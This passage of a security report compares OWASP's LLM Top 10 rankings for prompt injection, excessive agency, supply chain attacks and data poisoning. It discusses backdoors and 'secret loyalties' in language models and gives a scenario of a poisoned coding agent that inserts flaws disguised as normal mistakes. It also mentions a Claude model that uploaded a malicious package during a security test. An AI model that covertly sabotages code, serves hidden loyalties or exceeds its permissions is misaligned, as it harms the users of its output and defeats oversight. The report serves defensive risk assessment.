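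The table uses Respan's comparison of the three editions.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs. For example, an assistant that only has to read a mailbox may also be able to send email from it. This risk rose three places as companies moved from chatbots to agents, passing both supply chain attacks and poisoning. The other four risks in the table kept the same relative order from 2025 to 2026, so the one-place drops for supply chain attacks and poisoning don't show that either became less dangerous.

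The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they didn't want a single noisy year of incidents to overturn the practitioners' judgement. They thought a quarter was enough to move a risk noticeably when the votes and the incidents disagreed sharply. A simple calculation shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose each risk gets one score out of 100 from the votes and another from the incidents:

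combined score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score

In an example with invented scores, prompt injection scores 90 on votes and 10 on incidents, while misinformation (false output that people or programs believe) scores 30 on votes and 90 on incidents. Weighting votes at 75% and incidents at 25% gives prompt injection a combined score of 70 and misinformation 45. Equal weights would reverse their order, with prompt injection at 50 and misinformation at 60.

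According to Invicti, votes and incident counts diverged sharply on two risks, prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten by incident count alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incident count, and it finished seventh. The gaps for supply chain and poisoning were presumably smaller.

### Why prompt injection stayed first

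OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's conclusion that the public count understates the risk.

This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it. A company that finds a prompt injection flaw in its own application can fix it privately, whereas the maintainers of a popular package usually publish a warning so that users know to update. Under-reporting could therefore produce the same low number even if the defences were poor. To tell the two explanations apart, OWASP would need to know how many attacks companies faced, including those they blocked.

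Steve Wilson, who founded the list, also told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If he is right, better models probably don't explain the low count, though limits on what applications can do might.

The stronger argument for ranking injection first is that models still can't reliably separate instructions from data, so defences reduce the chance of a successful injection but can't eliminate it. Successful injections also do more harm when they target agents, because a manipulated agent can act on what it reads. These arguments would justify a high rank even without the incident data.

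The incident count for poisoning could be unreliable for a different reason. Backdoors that go unnoticed are not reported, so a low count could mean either that attacks are rare or that they succeed without being detected. It would be inconsistent to discount the low count for prompt injection but treat the one for poisoning as proof of safety.

The evidence for sensitive information disclosure is more straightforward, because the votes and the incidents agree. Respan says OWASP is most confident about this entry. The votes and incidents also agree on excessive agency. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, says they agree most clearly on that risk.

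Incident counts also don't measure cost. Mend.io, a security company, argues in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that practitioners focus on attackers, while the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The misinformation result supports the point about attackers but not the one about expense, because a simple count gives a hundred minor wrong answers more weight than one stolen signing key.

### What the list covers

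The list is for people building applications that contain a language model. OWASP has a separate list, first published in December 2025, for agents that use tools and keep memories between sessions. Neither list ranks the risks of training a frontier model.

This affects the order because someone who builds on a hosted model may see attempted injections every week but has no access to the training data. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, by a practitioner who writes as Eric (2026), lists the three risks Eric thought most important before reading the new list: prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much information. Supply chain and poisoning hadn't occurred to Eric. One person's guess is weak evidence about hundreds of voters, but it shows how easily someone who thinks about applications can overlook what happened to a model before they received it.

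Eric's explanation is that most entries concern what happens during a single request, such as what the model reads and what it may do. Supply chain attacks and poisoning contaminate things that last across requests, including models, packages and stored data. Checking each request's permissions doesn't replace checking where those things came from.

The same problem affects security testing. Respan points out that a tester can look for some risks just by talking to an agent, but needs access to the build pipeline, model registry and data sources to test for supply chain attacks and poisoning. If the tester didn't have that access, the test report should list those two risks as untested. Otherwise a company may take a good result on prompt injection as evidence that the whole system is secure.

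The 2026 edition also includes a diagram that uses rings instead of the numerical order. As Eric describes it, the outer ring shows how attackers get in, the middle ring shows weaknesses that make an attack worse, and the centre shows the harm. Defenders start with the harm they most need to avoid and work outwards. On this view, a hospital and a software publisher could reasonably choose different priorities from the same list.

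### The case for the second tier

People who rank the three risks below prompt injection usually cite the difficulty of the attacks, the lack of confirmed harm and existing controls. Each argument applies to some of these risks better than others.

An attacker generally needs more access or patience to poison a model than to attempt a prompt injection. Banerjee and Aarne call pretraining poisoning a "spray and pray" operation, and poisoning post-training data usually requires an insider. This is a reason to rank poisoning lower, but it is much weaker when the attacker is a government, which can recruit employees and wait years for results. The same reasoning doesn't apply well to leaked secrets. In October, LiteLLM's attacker started with one key that the company had accidentally published.

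Confirmed harm from poisoning is rare too. Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks are already happening, but their example is Pliny's claim about DeepSeek R1, which nobody has confirmed from the training data. They also give a reason to expect few attacks by ordinary criminals, who can make money more easily from ransomware or stolen data. For example, criminals who tried to bias a model's financial advice and trade on the result would have to predict how traders would use the advice, time their own trades and avoid regulators' attention.

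That reasoning may not hold for agents. A backdoor that makes a coding agent download and run a script, like the one Hu and colleagues planted, could give a criminal the access needed for ransomware. But other ways of gaining access take less work. Hu's most successful attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, while the criminals behind the March attack on LiteLLM reached its users by stealing a publishing credential.

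The lack of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its strength depends on how often people would discover a successful attack. Suppose attackers had backdoored ten widely used models. If each backdoor had a 20% chance of becoming public, the chance that none did would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the lack of confirmed cases would be fairly good evidence against ten attacks. If each had only a 5% chance, the chance that none did would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the lack of confirmed cases would tell us very little. Detectors handle subtle backdoors in language models badly, so 5% may well be closer to the truth.

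This argument for a lower rank applies only to poisoning. Attackers have repeatedly published malicious packages and model files, and researchers have found thousands of working keys in public places.

The better argument for supply chain attacks and secret leakage is that defenders already know what to do about them. Lock files and a short waiting period would normally have protected LiteLLM's users from both malicious releases, and revoking a leaked key makes every copy useless. Companies have no equally dependable way to find or remove a backdoor planted through data poisoning.

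However, a known control doesn't help a company that hasn't used it. LiteLLM's staff decided to revoke the exposed master key but didn't do it. GitGuardian found that most of the leaked secrets it had confirmed in 2022 still worked in 2026. The controls also depend on suppliers, and a company can't make all its suppliers rotate their keys.

Using defences to justify a lower rank is also inconsistent. OWASP keeps prompt injection first even though it believes that defences have prevented many incidents. If it treated supply chain attacks the same way, good defences wouldn't lower their rank either. A company can rank risks as they would be with no defences, or rank what remains after its defences, but it needs to use the same approach for all of them. The remaining risk is usually more useful for deciding what to do next.

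The main reason not to rank these risks lower is the damage they could do. A poisoned model can affect everyone whose input contains the trigger, a malicious package can collect the keys for the next attack, and people may keep using downloaded copies for years. But the damage can also be limited. A backdoor that responds only to one company's name may never affect anyone else, and a company that rents its model can switch to another supplier.

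Good system design can limit some of this damage, whatever caused it. OWASP advises developers to assume that the model will be fooled and to make sure nothing important breaks when it is. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told ReversingLabs that the permissions around a model can be predictable even though its behaviour may not be. For example, if an agent can read only one customer's record, neither an injected instruction nor a backdoor can make it copy the whole database.

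Restricting a model's permissions helps much less when the harm is in the answer itself. If a backdoored coding assistant writes an insecure login function, it is only doing its normal job, and the programmer then adds the function to the product. Limiting excessive agency therefore reduces the need for separate defences against poisoning, but doesn't remove it.

The second tier is a reasonable place for poisoning at a company that builds applications on someone else's model. The case for putting supply chain attacks there is weaker, because it relies on controls that many companies haven't adopted. The case is weakest for leaked secrets, which are common and easy for attackers to use.

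### The case for the top tier

The security industry has ranked poisoning higher in the past. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and the organisations most often chose poisoning as the attack that would affect them most. The interviews took place before ChatGPT, so we can infer little from them about how the organisations would have compared poisoning with prompt injection. Poisoning was still third on OWASP's 2023 list, when, according to Wilson, the risks were purely theoretical.

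It has fallen since then, even though experiments have made it look more practical. The fall may be justified, because companies had more immediate problems once they gave models access to email, databases and payment systems. But it suggests that the ranking reflects what practitioners encounter at work more than what researchers have shown to be possible.

Banerjee and Aarne make the strongest case for moving poisoning back up, at least for governments and the companies that supply them. They argue that customers punish companies for outages and that theft of model weights is getting more attention, but that few people are working on AI integrity, their term for protecting models against secret changes to their behaviour.

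An attack can sabotage a model, making it worse, or subvert it, making it serve the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to notice because the model's test scores fall. Subversion can take several forms, and the easiest to find is a consistent political bias, since evaluators can keep asking about political topics. However, people disagree about what counts as neutral, so a government test for bias could itself cause a political dispute.

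Basic backdoors are harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works in every test but fails to engage any target displaying a certain marker. They also cite research on inductive backdoors, in which a model learns both the trigger and the bad behaviour from examples that contain neither. Searching the training data for suspicious phrases wouldn't reveal such an attack.

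Banerjee and Aarne worry most about secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves someone's interests in many situations without needing a trigger. A model loyal to a foreign government might leave awkward facts out of an intelligence summary and also weaken security software. A model could also be loyal to the head of the company that made it. Banerjee and Aarne point to Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen as cases where powerful people in a company escaped proper oversight.

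Their concern about governments is partly about how much governments now use AI. They cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. These figures show rapid adoption, but not how many decisions depend on a model or how often anyone checks its output.

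#### A scenario set in 2028

Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the danger with a story in which Chinese intelligence poisons a leading coding agent:

1. The attackers steal the login details of several engineers at an AI company.
2. They use this access to study how the company filters its training data.
3. They fill public code repositories with poisoned examples designed to pass the filters.
4. The company trains its next coding agent on some of these examples.
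5. The agent adds subtle security flaws when it recognises signs of American software, but keeps them rare enough to look like normal mistakes.
6. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies use the code, and the attackers exploit the flaws.

The company discovers the backdoor nine months later. Nobody can easily tell which code is safe, so businesses and agencies have to rewrite huge amounts of it. The story also shows how the three risks can combine, because stolen credentials make the poisoning possible and the finished agent becomes a compromised component in other organizations' software.

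#### How much depends on future capabilities

The basic backdoor in this scenario doesn't require a model that schemes. Researchers have planted backdoors that make small models write insecure code or run an attacker's command. But nobody has publicly shown that an outsider could get such a precise and well-hidden backdoor past a frontier developer's filters and have it survive all the later training.

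Banerjee and Aarne sometimes overstate the existing evidence. They say Souly's result suggests that a small number of samples can poison models of any size, which goes well beyond what the gibberish experiments tested. They also cite Souly to support the claim that larger models are easier to backdoor, although Souly found that the number of documents needed hardly changed with model size.

The scale of the disaster depends on how people use AI as well as what it can do. In the story, AI writes about 95% of new code at top US technology companies, and most of it comes from a handful of agents. That is no longer far-fetched. The creator of Claude Code reported that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025. The story also assumes that code reviewers and security scanners miss most of the flaws for nine months, which is harder to judge.

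The risk from secret loyalties depends much more on future developments. When Banerjee and Aarne wrote their report, they thought models lacked the intelligence, situational awareness and autonomy that such a scheme would need, but they expected that to change soon. Agents have since shown that they can do serious harm on their own, as when a Claude model uploaded a malicious package during a security test. But breaking a rule while pursuing a task is different from secretly working for a particular person over a long period.

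An attacker would also have to give the model the right loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne say it is unclear whether pretraining poisoning is precise enough for this. But they think the method might not need to change much, because the same poisoned data that produces a simple bias in one model could produce more calculated behaviour in a more capable one. If they are right, developers may get little warning.

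Current evidence therefore supports treating backdoors as a top risk for a few kinds of organisation, such as frontier laboratories, weapons programmes and agencies that use one model for many sensitive tasks. Those organisations have good reason to prepare for secret loyalties, but the threat does not yet justify ranking poisoning above prompt injection in an ordinary business.

Banerjee and Aarne also want the US government to gather better evidence by organising exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models while intelligence agencies test the developers' infrastructure. If skilled teams repeatedly failed to get a backdoor past the filters and later training, developers could lower their estimate of the risk. If the teams succeeded with few resources, the second-tier ranking would be much harder to defend.

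### A scoring example

No single ranking suits every organisation, as two invented examples show. One is an insurer whose customer assistant uses a hosted model and can pay small claims. The other is a frontier developer that trains its own models and sells access to them.

Each risk gets a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood, damage, difficulty of detection and difficulty of recovery. The scores are illustrative judgements, not measurements. They combine as follows:

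priority = likelihood × (damage + detection + recovery)

Likelihood multiplies the rest because the other scores matter only if an attack succeeds.

| Organisation and risk | Likelihood | Damage | Detection | Recovery | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer: prompt injection | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 40 |
| Insurer: secret leakage | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 36 |
| Insurer: supply chain attack | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
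| Insurer: data poisoning | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Developer: prompt injection | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 40 |
| Developer: supply chain attack | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 36 |
| Developer: secret leakage | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 33 |
| Developer: data poisoning | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 30 |

The insurer gives poisoning a low score for recovery difficulty because it can switch to another supplier's model. The developer scores this risk higher because it may have to repeat months of training and warn every customer. The developer also gives leaked secrets a higher score for damage, since one of its keys might give access to model weights or training data. It gives leaks a lower score for likelihood than the insurer does, assuming that it has more staff to find and revoke exposed keys.

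The developer's most important judgement is the likelihood of poisoning, which is also the score with the least evidence behind it. Raising it from 2 to 3 increases the priority from 30 to 45 and moves poisoning from last place to first. Better detection would matter less, since a scanner that cut the detection score from 5 to 2 would lower the priority only from 30 to 24.

The insurer's ranking is less sensitive to this. Doubling the likelihood score for poisoning raises its priority from 10 to 20, which still leaves it last. The assistant's permissions affect the ranking more. If the insurer stops the assistant from paying claims and lowers the damage score for prompt injection from 3 to 2, prompt injection's priority falls to 35 and leaked secrets rank first.

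A five-point scale also hides large differences between rare events. Suppose a poisoned model would cost the developer $2 billion, while prompt injection costs it $10 million every year. Poisoning would have the same average yearly cost if its chance were 0.5% a year:

$2 billion × 0.005 = $10 million

At a chance of 0.1%, the average cost of poisoning would be $2 million a year, and at 1% it would be $20 million. Someone could reasonably give both chances a score of 1, even though poisoning would rank below prompt injection at 0.1% and above it at 1%. A developer should therefore write down the probability it assumed and its reasons, instead of relying on the final score.

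Each organisation also has to consider what it can change. The insurer can't inspect its supplier's training data, so it would do better to limit the assistant's permissions, ask the supplier about its checks and keep a second model ready. Of the two, only the developer can check the data before training, and nobody else can do those checks if it gives poisoning a low priority because its customers worry more about prompt injection.

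The company behind the coding assistant is more like the developer, because it trains and distributes its own model. Customers who download the weights may keep using them after a warning, so even a fairly small company should score poisoning high on recovery difficulty.

### What the law requires

A company has the same legal duties however it ranks the three risks. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour or output. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pretrained components used in training, which overlaps with supply chain attacks.

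High-risk systems include AI used for purposes such as recruitment and pricing health insurance, and AI in some regulated products. An ordinary coding assistant usually wouldn't count. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Separately, the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and the infrastructure they run on.

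Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, already affects companies that sell software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn their national response team within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, as Constantin (2026) explains in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…* They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, and the law's remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027.

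The Cyber Resilience Act covers products, not how buyers use them, so it doesn't regulate an insurer's decision to give its assistant too much access to customer accounts. If the coding assistant's publisher sells a downloadable program and learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it, the publisher probably has to report the flaw within a day. It therefore needs to decide in advance who will make that report and keep records of which customers received which version.
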